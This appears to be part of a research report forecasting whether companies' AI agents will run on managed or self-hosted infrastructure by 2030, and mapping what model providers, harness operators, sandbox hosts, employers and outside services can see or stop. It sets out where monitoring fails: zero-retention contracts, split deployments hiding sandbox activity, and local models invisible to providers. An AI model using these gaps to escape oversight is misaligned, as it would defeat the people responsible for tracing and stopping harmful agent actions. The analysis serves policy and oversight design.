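| Fear of dependence on one provider | Towards self-hosted | Moderate | Harness |
| Agents make migration cheaper | Faster in either direction | Moderate, but uncertain | Harness and session record |
| Agents make server administration cheaper | Towards self-hosted | Weak in 2026, probably growing | Harness and sandbox |

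## A worked forecast of the mix to 2030

No published survey seems to measure who operates the harness for most of a company's agents. A forecast therefore has to take its starting point from surveys on related subjects, and that starting point affects the result more than the growth rate does.

### A figure with no source

*Cloud AI Agent in 2026*, a buyer's guide from MoClaw, which sells managed agents, puts 73% of enterprise agent deployments on managed cloud services, up from 41% in 2024. It credits an enterprise AI survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz but doesn't name a specific document.

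*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), the firm's own report on its survey of 100 very large companies, doesn't contain the 73% figure. The closest result is that about 80% of the companies are comfortable having AI labs host their models directly, up from about 40% in March 2024. That result is about models, not agents, and a company can be comfortable with an arrangement without using it. The 73% could not be traced any further, so it gets no weight here.

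A rise from 41% to 73% in two years is growth of about 0.68 a year in log-odds. Extrapolating that rate would have given a forecast of 98% managed by the end of 2030.

### What the better surveys measure

The technology news site VentureBeat regularly surveys organisations with at least 100 employees, the same minimum size used in the forecast questions. It asks where they expect the main control plane for their agents to be at the end of 2026. The control plane is a layer above the harness and controls which agents exist and what each may access.

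The answers vary a great deal. In January and February, about 35% expected a hybrid of a provider's tools and outside ones, according to VentureBeat. In a later wave of 107 enterprises, the figures were 53% for a hybrid and 14% for a provider-managed service (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). In the August wave of 169, they were 33% and 26% (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

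If these were random samples, chance would produce a 20-point drop in the hybrid share less than once in a thousand times. Companies don't change their plans that fast either. The most likely explanation is that different kinds of companies answered, and Marshall says the tracker's leading platform has changed from wave to wave along with its sample.

The managed share also depends heavily on how the hybrid answers are counted. If every hybrid company had a provider running most of its harnesses, the managed share would be 67% in the earlier wave and 59% in the August one. If none did, it would be 14% and 26%. Splitting the hybrids evenly gives a little over 40% in both waves, and that agreement is mildly reassuring.

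The true share for harnesses is probably somewhat higher, because a company can keep its own control plane and still let a provider run the agents under it. Microsoft's managed tools appear in 70% of the companies' systems in Plumb's wave, but 85% of the companies use at least two orchestration tools, so the 70% figure doesn't show where most of their agents run. Vendor rankings don't show this either. A third of the August respondents who named a main platform chose OpenAI, but that category includes its Agents SDK, which developers run in their own software.

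Docker, which makes software for running containers, surveyed more than 800 developers and decision-makers. It found that 51% run agents in public clouds, 40% on their own premises and 32% on serverless platforms, where the provider manages the servers. These answers overlap because 79% use more than one environment. We can't treat the 51% as the share using managed platforms, because it can include companies that run their own harnesses on rented cloud machines.

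Usage data is no better. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, can count the tokens that agents use through it, but not those used by a model on the user's own machine. Its users are also unusual. 吕 (2026), in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*, reports that by 1 November Chinese models had led American ones on OpenRouter for 27 weeks in a row. Downloads of self-hosted programs such as OpenClaw are a poor guide too, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly and many people install a program and then abandon it.

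A reasonable estimate is that, at the end of 2026, 50% of organisations deploying new agents will have a provider operating the harness for most of those agents, though anything from 35% to 65% is quite plausible. The forecast uses three starting points: 35% (weighted 0.35), 50% (0.40) and 65% (0.25). The 35% starting point gets more weight than the 65% one because splitting the hybrids evenly gives a figure nearer 40% than 50%.

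### The model and the sandbox

Providers run a much larger share of the models. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives the main results of *2026* (2026), a report on company spending by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The results draw on a September survey of about 400 American decision-makers. Open models' share of the tokens that US companies used rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The difference is explained by their lower price, which averaged $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models.

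Many of those open models run on a provider's machines. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor builds on a Chinese open model and runs it through the hosting firm Fireworks. If companies generate about half of open-model tokens on their own machines, which is a guess, providers run the model for roughly 90% of all tokens.

Few companies seem to be preparing to change this. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) asked which platforms companies were considering for their next compute purchase. Of the 62 that named one, 8% mentioned a cluster of their own processors and 5% a self-managed open-source system. All such survey data may be unreliable, though, because 27% of respondents couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, and some might not know who runs their harness either.

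Providers operate fewer sandboxes than harnesses because some managed deployments are split. If a quarter of managed deployments are split now and two-fifths are split by 2030, the managed share of sandboxes falls from about 36% to 31%.

| Part | Managed at the end of 2026 | Managed at the end of 2030 | Likely range in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 80% | 60–95% |
| Harness | About 50% | 52% | 15–80% |
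| Sandbox | 36% | 31% | 10–55% |

The figures for models and sandboxes are judgements. The 52% for harnesses is the average result of the calculation that follows, but the range of results is so wide that the average is a poor guide to what to expect.

### How much the rate matters

If the managed share is 50% at the end of 2026 and its log-odds grow by 0.1 a year, it reaches 60% at the end of 2030. Growth of 0.3 a year gives 77%, and 0.6 gives 92%. If 15% of organisations will always run their own harness, the same rates give 58%, 70% and 80%. The 15% figure comes from the middle of the range that fitted popular email domains, and no evidence about agents confirms it.

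**A rate of 0.1 a year** has a weight of 0.35. Email and company computing changed at 0.10 to 0.14 a year. Published forecasts for computing in general imply similar rates for the shift away from company premises, at 0.04 a year in the expectations of Uptime's respondents and 0.12 in Synergy's forecast. Neither concerns agents, but they make the slow rate the natural default.

**0.3 a year (weight 0.25).** The historical rates describe everything in use, but the main question is about new agents, and new choices change faster. Companies also have much less invested in their current arrangement. *AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a guide by the marketing firm Digital Applied, cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that only 17% of organisations had deployed agents by August 2025 and that more than 60% expected to within two years. Most organisations deploying an agent in 2030 will therefore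 have started recently, and newcomers to email mostly chose a provider.

Companies that already have agents also keep changing them. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% of the companies in an October survey had replaced the model in a working system within a year. But 70% of those needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and VentureBeat argues that a managed platform is harder to replace than a model because permissions, logs and credentials have to move. Two-thirds of Plumb's respondents planned to change platforms within a year, but usually fewer companies switch than plan to.

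**A rate of 0.6 a year gets a weight of 0.10.** The AI market has changed this fast before. Open models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19% in one year, a gain of 0.64 in log-odds. But *Executive Summary*, a digest that draws on Menlo Ventures (2025), reports that their share had fallen from 19% to 11% the year before. The two reports may not measure exactly the same thing. If they do, the share ended the two years where it started, and a forecast that extended the first year's fall would have badly missed the second year's rise. Sustaining 0.6 a year for four years would need a continuing cause, such as providers reserving their best models for their own platforms. This rate gets some weight mainly because such a cause is possible.

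**−0.3 a year (weight 0.30).** In this reversal case, local models become good enough for most tasks and agents take over much of the server maintenance. The managed share falls from 50% to 26%. That could happen if, for example, 35% of organisations ran both the model and the harness themselves and 40% of the rest rented a harness.

### How likely is the reversal?

The best evidence for a reversal is how quickly companies have adopted open-weight models. Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that these models' share of enterprise tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, according to an index by the data company Databricks. Another four months of the same growth in odds would take the share to 72%, but extrapolating would be unwise because a few large customers moving one busy job to a cheaper model could cause such a jump. Still, the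 rise shows that companies will switch quickly when an open model is good enough and much cheaper.

For the share of self-hosted models to rise from 10% to 35% by the end of 2030, its log-odds would have to grow by about 0.4 a year. That is slower than open models grew in Menlo's figures last year, so the reversal wouldn't require unprecedented growth. But companies would have to run the models themselves, and so far they have been able to get the price advantage just as easily from hosting firms. Buying hardware also looks unattractive, since 81% of the companies running AI in production told VentureBeat that the processors they use are idle at least half the time.

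Vendor surveys make a reversal seem closer than this forecast does. In research commissioned by Actian (2026), a data software company, 76% of respondents said deploying AI outside the cloud had become more important. *SA companies are shunning public cloud for AI workloads* (Davison, 2026) describes a survey of 1,500 architects in nine markets for Cloudera, another data company. It found that South African organisations were moving AI out of the public cloud fastest. Neither survey shows who operates the harness, nor do those by Cisco, Broadcom and Cloudian.

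A weight of 0.30 is a compromise between these considerations. A reader who expects 2026's progress in small models to continue could reasonably raise it to 0.45, and one who thinks companies will always prefer to rent could lower it to 0.15.

### Probabilities for the three questions

The table combines each starting point with each rate, using the 15% floor. It gives the managed share at the end of 2030.

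| Managed at the end of 2026 | −0.3 a year | 0.1 a year | 0.3 a year | 0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 15% | 43% | 59% | 75% |
| 50% | 26% | 58% | 70% | 80% |
| 65% | 42% | 70% | 78% | 83% |

Each cell's probability is its row's weight times its column's weight. This treats the two as independent, which is a simplification. Question 1 covers all of 2030 rather than its last day, but using the middle of the year doesn't move any cell across 50%.

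These probabilities are an illustration built for this reference, and they are only as good as the weights.

| Question | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Most organisations deploying new agents in 2030 mainly use a managed harness | 58% |
| 2. The same holds in every year from 2027 to 2030 | 30% |
| 3. Most agent tasks in late 2030 run on a managed harness | 50% |

For question 1, the cells above 50% add up to 58%.

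Question 2 fails in every row that starts at 35% and in every reversal. In the 50% row, the reading for 2027 could fall on either side of 50%, so the other three cells count half. The total is just under 32%. Four surveys also give four chances for a stray result below 50%, so the table has 30%.

Question 3 needs a different calculation because its scope is wider. Suppose that in 2030 coding tools that employees start for themselves do 40% of tasks, agents built into other software do 30%, and agents that the organisation has set up do the other 30%. If providers operate the harness for 25% of the tasks done by employees' tools, 95% of those done by built-in agents and 40% of those done by the organisation's agents, their overall share is 50.5%. Moving ten percentage points of tasks from employees' tools to built-in agents raises that share to 57.5%, and moving ten points the other way lowers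 it to 43.5%.

Nobody knows which of these divisions is most accurate. Coding accounted for $34 billion of the $77.3 billion a year that companies were spending on AI applications, according to 岳, but a long coding job costs far more than a short reply to a customer, so coding's share of tasks must be much smaller. Wang and colleagues found that large companies expect to replace some of their own AI systems with packaged applications, which would raise the managed share, but coding agents can start many jobs without anyone asking. A probability of about 50% that agents will mostly run on managed platforms seems right.

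### Which assumption matters most

The forecast for question 1 is most sensitive to the present managed share. If a good survey showed that this share was already 50% or 65%, the probability would rise from 58% to 70%. If it showed 35%, the probability would fall to 35%. The forecast for question 2 is even more sensitive, with a probability of 70% at the highest starting share and zero at the lowest.

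The weight on the reversal comes next. Cutting it from 0.30 to 0.15, and scaling up the weights on the other rates to match, raises the probability for question 1 to 70%. Raising the weight to 0.45 lowers the probability to 45%. Moving 0.10 of weight from the slow rate to the fast one adds less than four points. Removing the floor or raising it to 20% changes nothing, because none of the twelve cells crosses 50%. The floor would matter a great deal for a forecast of whether the managed share will pass 80%.

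Surveying a thousand companies about who runs their agent harness would improve this forecast the most, much more than a better growth curve would.

No published forecast seems to cover the same question, so these numbers are hard to check against anyone else's. Gartner forecasts how many organisations will use agents and how many applications will include them. VentureBeat's respondents look ahead only to the end of 2026. For later years, VentureBeat quotes an executive at the software company WSO2, who expects companies to combine several vendors, and one at the consulting firm PwC, who expects more unified systems but doubts that companies will settle on a single one. Either outcome is compatible with a managed share of 30% or of 80%.

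### The technology that kept not dying

The history of optical lithography is a good reason to give substantial weight to outcomes that most experts would dismiss. Chipmakers use optical lithography to print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon. Finer circuits need shorter wavelengths or better optics, so engineers expected light to reach a limit and X-rays or electron beams to replace it. They repeatedly predicted that the limit was near, then had to revise it. Rebecca Henderson studied these failed predictions in 1995, and chipmakers were still using optical machines decades later.

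Murmann and Frenken list her study as a case where the technology life cycle failed as a forecasting tool. In their summary, the outcome depended on users' needs, on where firms chose to invest, and on unexpected improvements in components and in the technologies used alongside them. The experts could be right about the physics of a given lens and still wrong about the limit, because somebody would build a better lens. Continued investment in the old technology also kept making it harder to replace.

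The current case against companies running their own harness also rests on crashes, expired logins and constant upkeep, which reflect the limits of their software and staff in 2026. If agents learn to do this upkeep reliably, that case will weaken. MoClaw's advice that self-hosting was right in 2022 but usually isn't in 2026 could well be correct now and no longer hold in 2030.

The same reasoning applies to managed platforms. Self-hosted sandboxes partly removed one obstacle only months after early 2026, when one could have argued that banks and hospitals would never let a provider run their agents because their files had to stay in-house. The lithography case therefore favours neither side, but it counts against any forecast that treats today's obstacles as permanent, and it is partly why the reversal gets a probability as high as 0.30.

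It is only one case, though, and Henderson chose it because the forecasts had failed. Engineers have also correctly predicted roughly when many other technologies would end, but few people write papers about those.

### Signs that should change the forecast

Each sign below changes one set of weights, with the rest scaled to fit. The last column shows the new probability for question 1, which was 58% before the change.

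| When to check | Sign | Change to the forecast | Question 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2028 | A survey with the wording of question 1 puts the managed share for 2027 above 60% | Drop the 35% starting point | 70% |
| Early 2028 | The same survey puts it below 40% | Keep only the 35% starting point | 35% |
| End of 2027 | Open models pass 35% of US companies' tokens, and companies run most of them on their own machines | Reversal from 0.30 to 0.40 | 50% |
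| End of 2027 | Open models fall back below 15% of tokens | Reversal from 0.30 to 0.20 | 66% |
| End of 2028 | Anthropic, OpenAI or Google keeps its best model exclusive to its own agent platform for six months | Fast rate from 0.10 to 0.40 | 72% |
| End of 2028 | A machine costing under $4,000 runs a model that can do 90% of the repairs in the power-electronics tests and half of the tasks that add a function | Reversal from 0.30 to 0.45 | 45% |
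| Any time before 2030 | An attack on a managed platform exposes the credentials of thousands of customers | Reversal from 0.30 to 0.35 | 54% |

A 2027 reading below 50% would also settle question 2 as a no, three years early.

The size of each change is a judgement, and the changes overlap. A cheap machine that could do most of an agent's work would raise the share of open models, so a forecaster who saw both signs should count most of that evidence only once.

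## What can be observed at each place an agent runs

If an agent deletes the wrong database in 2030, where its parts run will largely determine who can find out why and who could have stopped it. An observation point is a place in the system where someone can see, record or stop what an agent does. Six parties have one: the model provider, the operator of the harness and session record, the sandbox host, the computing provider that rents out the underlying machines, the employer, and the outside services on which the agent acts.

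### One repair, seen by six parties

To fix the online shop's double charges, the agent reads the ticket and some of the payment code, installs a software package, runs a test, edits a file and pushes the change to the code host. Suppose an attacker has tampered with the package so it contacts an unknown server during installation and prints nothing about it. The table lists what each party could see if it looked, assuming the shop rents cloud machines for the parts it runs itself.

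| Party | Fully managed | Split | Self-hosted harness | Fully self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The ticket, the code the agent opened, its commands and their output | The same | The same | Nothing |
| Harness operator | Provider: the whole session record | Provider: the whole session record | Shop: the whole session record | Shop: the whole session record |
| Sandbox host | Provider: files, processes and the unknown connection | Shop: the same | Shop: the same | Shop: the same |
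| Computing provider | Machine use and traffic of the agent provider | Machine use and traffic of the shop's sandbox | The same, plus the shop's harness | The same, plus the shop's model |
| Employer (the shop) | The session record, if the provider shares it, and the shop's own systems | The same, plus the sandbox | Everything except the provider's checks on the model | Everything it chooses to record |
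| Code host | The edited file and the account that pushed it | The same | The same | The same |

Only the sandbox host can link the unknown server to the package that contacted it. The computing provider's traffic records might include the server's address, but not which program opened the connection or whether it should have. The model provider learns nothing about the connection, because the harness passes on only the installation command's output.

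A company that moves the sandbox and then the harness in-house doesn't change what the model provider can observe. To keep the provider from observing anything, the company also has to run the model itself.

### Model providers

A model provider handles requests from many customers, so it can notice things that no single customer could. It runs automated classifiers that score text for signs of misuse, and it can refuse a request or suspend an account. A suspension cuts an agent off from its model wherever the harness runs.

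The provider can learn a lot from what users submit. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how people running an influence operation used ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed their worries about security.

Providers act on some of what they see. Anthropic (2026) reported in July that it had banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, up from the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) had reported in January for the previous half-year. The almost eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or a stricter threshold, and the total doesn't show which. It also includes bans for breaking rules about where customers may be located, and it doesn't separate agents from chatbots.

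Case studies are more informative about what monitoring can catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from cyberattacks to biological misuse. Only one case, which involved illicit distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs), targeted the company's strongest models. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, or misuse of them may have been rarer or harder to find. The report includes only operations that were caught, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

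Each provider also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that operators may use different models at different stages. If an agent used several companies' models, each company would likewise see only part of what it did, even if its owner had nothing to hide.

A provider's right to look at a customer's activity comes mostly from their contract. US law also requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both automated detection and user reports for services covered by that act.

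Governments can ask for data as well. According to Anthropic, a US agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, but that request alone doesn't oblige the company to hand anything over. National security law gives the government further powers, and Anthropic received between 0 and 99 national security letters and orders in 2024. An agency can obtain only what the provider still has, and some customers pay for an arrangement under which the provider keeps none of their data.

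### What no-retention contracts hide

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider stores neither the prompt nor the response after processing a request. Real-time classifiers still check this traffic, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains, so the provider can refuse a request that looks dangerous on its own.

It loses the ability to compare requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data-extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that may be visible only across many requests. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required 30 days' retention for its strongest models on every cloud that offers them. By default, its staff can't read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

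OpenAI chose differently, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls while automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the text on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity, and the customer gets the full alert. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material for manual review.

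Anthropic soon offered something similar. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems check a rolling window of that data and send flags to the customer's staff. The Stack points out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The system is due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the publicly available Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications.

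Both designs work well when a criminal has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. They work less well when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the suspect then holds the evidence. OpenAI could still suspend the account, but its staff would have to decide without reading what triggered the alert.

Outsiders also have to trust much of what they are told. When OpenAI announced its system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* objected that nobody else could check whether it traced patterns without staff reading the text, at least until a promised white paper appeared. OpenAI now cites the paper in its documentation. A paper lets outsiders judge the design, but they would need access to the running system to confirm that it matches.

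When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, the model's maker may be unable to see how the customer uses it, even though the maker knows the model best. AWS says that some makers require Amazon to do human review of content as a condition of using their models on Bedrock. AWS does this review inside its own boundary and doesn't share the content with the maker. AWS's *Data retention* also describes a Bedrock mode in which AWS neither stores requests and responses nor shares them with the maker.

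Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude their managed agent services from zero retention and keep sessions until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes an exception for the version of Claude Managed Agents that customers run themselves, where the customer stores the transcripts. A company that insists on zero retention therefore has a reason to run its own harness rather than rent one. If many do, providers will lose the most complete records of some of the most sensitive work.

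### The harness and its session record

The harness operator sees more than the model provider, because the harness decides what text goes into each request. A good session record keeps the original steps of a long job even after the harness shortens them for the model. Anthropic says customers can reconstruct a whole run from the record in its managed service. A manager who wants to know why the agent changed the refund code can go back to the step where it first opened the file, even if later requests to the model no longer included that step.

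The harness is also the best place to stop an action before it happens, because it can refuse a tool call or wait for a person to approve it. Customers of the managed service can interrupt a run or redirect it with a new message, according to Anthropic. But the operator sees only the output a command returns, not what else it does inside the sandbox. In Anthropic's design, the harness also has no access to credentials.

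How much of this the customer can use depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten provide detailed traces of what the agent did, and another six provide only a summary of its reasoning. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four run autonomously with no documented way to pause or stop them, including the business platforms HubSpot Breeze and IBM watsonx. On some business platforms, the customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

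The index probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and didn't test the agents. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. They found nothing public for 135 of 240 entries about safety, but a company may have controls it doesn't describe publicly. The index also closed before Claude Managed Agents existed. Even so, a customer choosing a product has to rely on much the same public documents.

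Running the harness in-house doesn't guarantee a good record either. Many of the open-source harnesses compared in early 2026 had no audit trail for security events. A company that downloads a harness may have the right to see everything but find that the harness kept no record of it.

### What a split deployment hides from the provider

In a split deployment, the provider still receives the input and output of every tool call. It doesn't see files the agent never opens, processes that return no output, or the network connections the code makes. Anthropic's *Security model* states that the company doesn't inspect the customer's sandbox image or verify what runs there, and that it can't detect a supply-chain compromise in the image. It also couldn't detect the tampered package in the shop's repair.

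The provider receives the data that a tool returns to the agent, largely regardless of how sensitive it is. If the agent prints a customer's address while debugging, the address goes to Anthropic, but if it runs a script that processes a million addresses and returns "done", none of them do. Similarly, Anthropic says that when companies run Claude Code sessions on their own machines, copies of the repository and the finished builds stay there, while the content of the session still goes to Anthropic.

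Even the provider's copy of the agent's memory can differ from what the agent read. Anthropic protects a read-only memory store against changes sent back from the sandbox, but a command running in the sandbox can alter the local copy. Later steps in that session may then read the altered version.

The provider can end the session, which stops further instructions from reaching the sandbox, but it has no direct control over a process already running there. The sandbox host is responsible for controlling that process and has strong tools for doing so. On Cloudflare, for instance, the customer can restrict which domains an agent may reach, run its own code on every outgoing request, read logs and open a shell in a running sandbox. The shop could have blocked the unknown server by allowing, in advance, only the few addresses the agent needed. If the sandbox were inside the shop's own network,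 the shop could also apply its existing audit logging and security tools.

The host doesn't record the reason for an action. Its logs might show a process deleting a file, but not the ticket or planted text that led the agent to delete it. An investigator also needs the session record, and in a split deployment must get part of the evidence from the provider and the rest from the customer. Evidence on the host can also expire. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* puts the standard lifetime of Google's managed sandboxes at seven days, so an investigator who starts a month later may have only the session record.

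### Computing providers

A company that rents out machines knows who pays for them, how large they are, how long they run and how much traffic they send. It can also switch a machine off. Its contracts and commercial interests usually keep it from examining what customers run.

Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments use computing providers as intermediaries. Providers would secure the machines, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify customers' claims about what they are doing, and help enforce the rules by cutting off violators. There are few large providers, and they already bill for usage, so they could do some of this without reading anybody's data.

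The proposal suits training large models much better than running agents. A training run can occupy thousands of processors for months and stands out in the bills. A harness is a small program that can share a rented machine with a website, and if it calls a model elsewhere, its computing bill is negligible. The agent that repaired power converters on a desktop DGX Spark had no computing provider. After an incident, identity checks could still help establish who rented the machine, but they wouldn't show that it was running an agent.

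These duties also have little legal force so far. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and the proposal apparently never became a final rule.

Encryption limits what computing providers can read more than what model providers can read. Ordinary encryption protects text in storage and on its way to the model, but the model provider normally has to decrypt it to produce an answer. Confidential computing also keeps data encrypted in the machine's memory while programs use it, and the hardware can produce a signed report of which software is running (attestation). The machine's owner then can't read the data through ordinary administrative access, but someone with physical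 access may still be able to. Researchers showed in 2025 that equipment attached to a machine's memory could extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD systems, including keys used for attestation.

If a managed platform ran entirely in this way, its operator would normally see only what the software inside was programmed to report, so any monitoring would have to be part of that software. This need not be bad for oversight. As long as the hardware was physically secure, attestation would let a customer confirm that a monitor sends out only alert categories, which would partly answer the complaint that outsiders can't check such systems. But somebody would still have to examine the software and agree that its alerts are good enough.

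### Employers and agents on their own machines

An employer can inspect company laptops, watch its own network, control staff accounts and read its invoices. It can remove a program or block an address. When employees start agents on their own computers, the employer may be the only party besides the user that can see what happens on the machine.

If an employee's local harness calls a rented model, an employer monitoring the network can see an encrypted connection to the provider but not the agent's commands. If the model also runs on the laptop, there may be no connection to see. The employer then has to inspect the device, and can only do so if it already knows there is something to look for.

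Underhill (2026), in *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot*, warned in June that local agents pose new problems of visibility and governance. Few measurements of these problems exist. The closest are VentureBeat's surveys, in which one in five enterprises couldn't stop a runaway agent's spending and many respondents weren't sure which of their models were open-weight. Those answers cover agents and models of every kind, so they show that many employers know little about their AI systems, but not that local agents are the main reason.

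Agents that run locally can still be monitored. Anthropic's Compliance API, a service for corporate administrators, collects transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on employees' machines and stores them for six years by default. An employer that uses it may have a better record of a local agent than of some managed ones. The API doesn't capture local sessions under zero retention, so a company that chose zero retention for privacy doesn't get this record. It also covers only Anthropic's products, so an employer would need separate monitoring for an employee's OpenClaw installation that uses another company's model.

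Employers have a strong but limited right to monitor what runs on their own equipment. In the EU, data-protection law requires a legal basis for monitoring staff and limits it to what is proportionate. German works councils have a say over technical systems that can track employees' behaviour. Logging an agent often means monitoring its user too, because the transcript shows what the user was working on minute by minute.

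### Outside services and agent identifiers

The code host receives the fix whichever arrangement the shop uses, and it can reject the change or revoke the token. The payments database and the package registry likewise receive the agent's requests. Apart from the employer's, these are the only observation points that also cover fully self-hosted agents. But each service's operator can observe only that service's part of the job, and usually can't tell whether a person or an agent is using the account.

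In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed three measures for observing agents: identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. A website could use an identifier to decide whether to admit an agent and whom to contact if something went wrong. They suggested that computing providers and tool providers could help collect this information for agents that run outside large platforms.

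Agent identifiers are not yet widely used. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 21 have no documented default of telling users or third parties that they are AI. Only seven publish the stable names and internet addresses that a website needs to recognise them, and six look like ordinary browser traffic to websites. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check the signature against OpenAI's published key.

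The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows why a developer might not choose to identify its agents. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. A shop that can recognise agents can also block them, including agents that customers sent to compare prices.

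The most serious problem with identifiers is that careful developers adopt them first. A website operator who sees a valid signature knows that the agent's developer is accountable, but learns nothing about unsigned traffic. Refusing all unsigned traffic would also shut out most human visitors. Identifiers are therefore better for assigning responsibility among cooperative companies than for finding dangerous agents. No general law in the US or the EU requires an agent to carry one. The closest is an EU AI Act rule that people must be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, but a notice in a chat window doesn't help a code host identify who or what is using an access token.

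Activity logs raise a different objection, because a log detailed enough to trace a mistake by an agent also contains much of what the user read, wrote and bought. If providers held such logs for everybody, thieves and governments would be tempted to go after them. The new monitoring systems keep the logs with the customer, which reduces that danger but leaves the evidence with a party that may want to get rid of it.

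### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work. The supplier and the organisation that uses the system must each keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The words "under their control" make this duty depend on how the agent is deployed. With a fully managed agent, the provider would normally hold the session record. A company that runs its own harness would have to keep the record itself. In a split deployment, the provider would keep the session record and the customer would keep any sandbox logs, so neither might have a full account unless their contract required them to share.

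The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council then backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Under the new dates, the duty would apply to stand-alone systems for roughly the last three years of the forecast period.

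Its main weakness is that it covers few agents. "High-risk" refers to listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing, so an agent that sorts job applications would probably need logs while the one that repairs the shop's payment code would not. Yet the second agent can write to a live payment system, where a mistake could charge thousands of people twice. Lawmakers chose the list by what a system decides about people, which made sense for software that produces a score or a recommendation but is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do with its credentials.

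## Choosing where to place oversight while the mix is uncertain

A regulator drafting rules in 2027 won't know where agents will be running in 2031, but it can calculate how much each observation point would cover under different mixes and favour the points that work in all of them.

### From a mix to coverage

In a hypothetical managed-heavy mix, 45% of tasks are fully managed, 30% are split, 15% run on a self-hosted harness that calls a provider's model, and 10% are fully self-hosted. Providers then run the model for 90% of tasks, the harness for 75% and the sandbox for 45%. This mix is an optimistic case for managed platforms, because 75% is near the top of the forecast's likely range for harnesses.

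Counting tasks gives a misfiled invoice the same weight as a stolen customer database. To allow for risk, let *f* be the share of tasks that are fully self-hosted, and suppose each of these is *r* times as likely to be harmful as any other task. Their share of all harmful tasks is

*rf* / (*rf* + 1 − *f*)

With *f* at 10% and *r* at 4, this is 0.4/1.3, or about 31%, so model providers receive the calls for only 69% of harmful tasks.

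The forecast's reversal case can be used as the local-heavy mix. In that case, 35% of tasks are fully self-hosted, 39% run on a self-hosted harness with a provider's model, 10% are split and 16% are fully managed. The table keeps *r* at 4.

| Who could observe the task | Managed-heavy: all tasks | Managed-heavy: harmful tasks | Local-heavy: all tasks | Local-heavy: harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
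| Model providers | 90% | 69% | 65% | 32% |
| Providers that run the harness | 75% | 58% | 26% | 13% |
| Providers that run the sandbox | 45% | 35% | 16% | 8% |
| None of these providers | 10% | 31% | 35% | 68% |

The percentages overlap because every task on a managed harness also uses a provider's model. Adding checks at the harness therefore provides more information about those tasks but doesn't cover any additional ones. Only employers and outside services can observe the tasks in the last row.

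Those two placements work best when the mix is uncertain. If four in five harmful tasks had to go through a bank, a code host or another outside service, those services would handle part of each of those tasks in either mix. Model providers remain useful in both mixes, though much less so for harmful tasks. Rules that apply only to managed harnesses work well in the managed-heavy mix but don't cover seven in eight harmful tasks in the local-heavy one.

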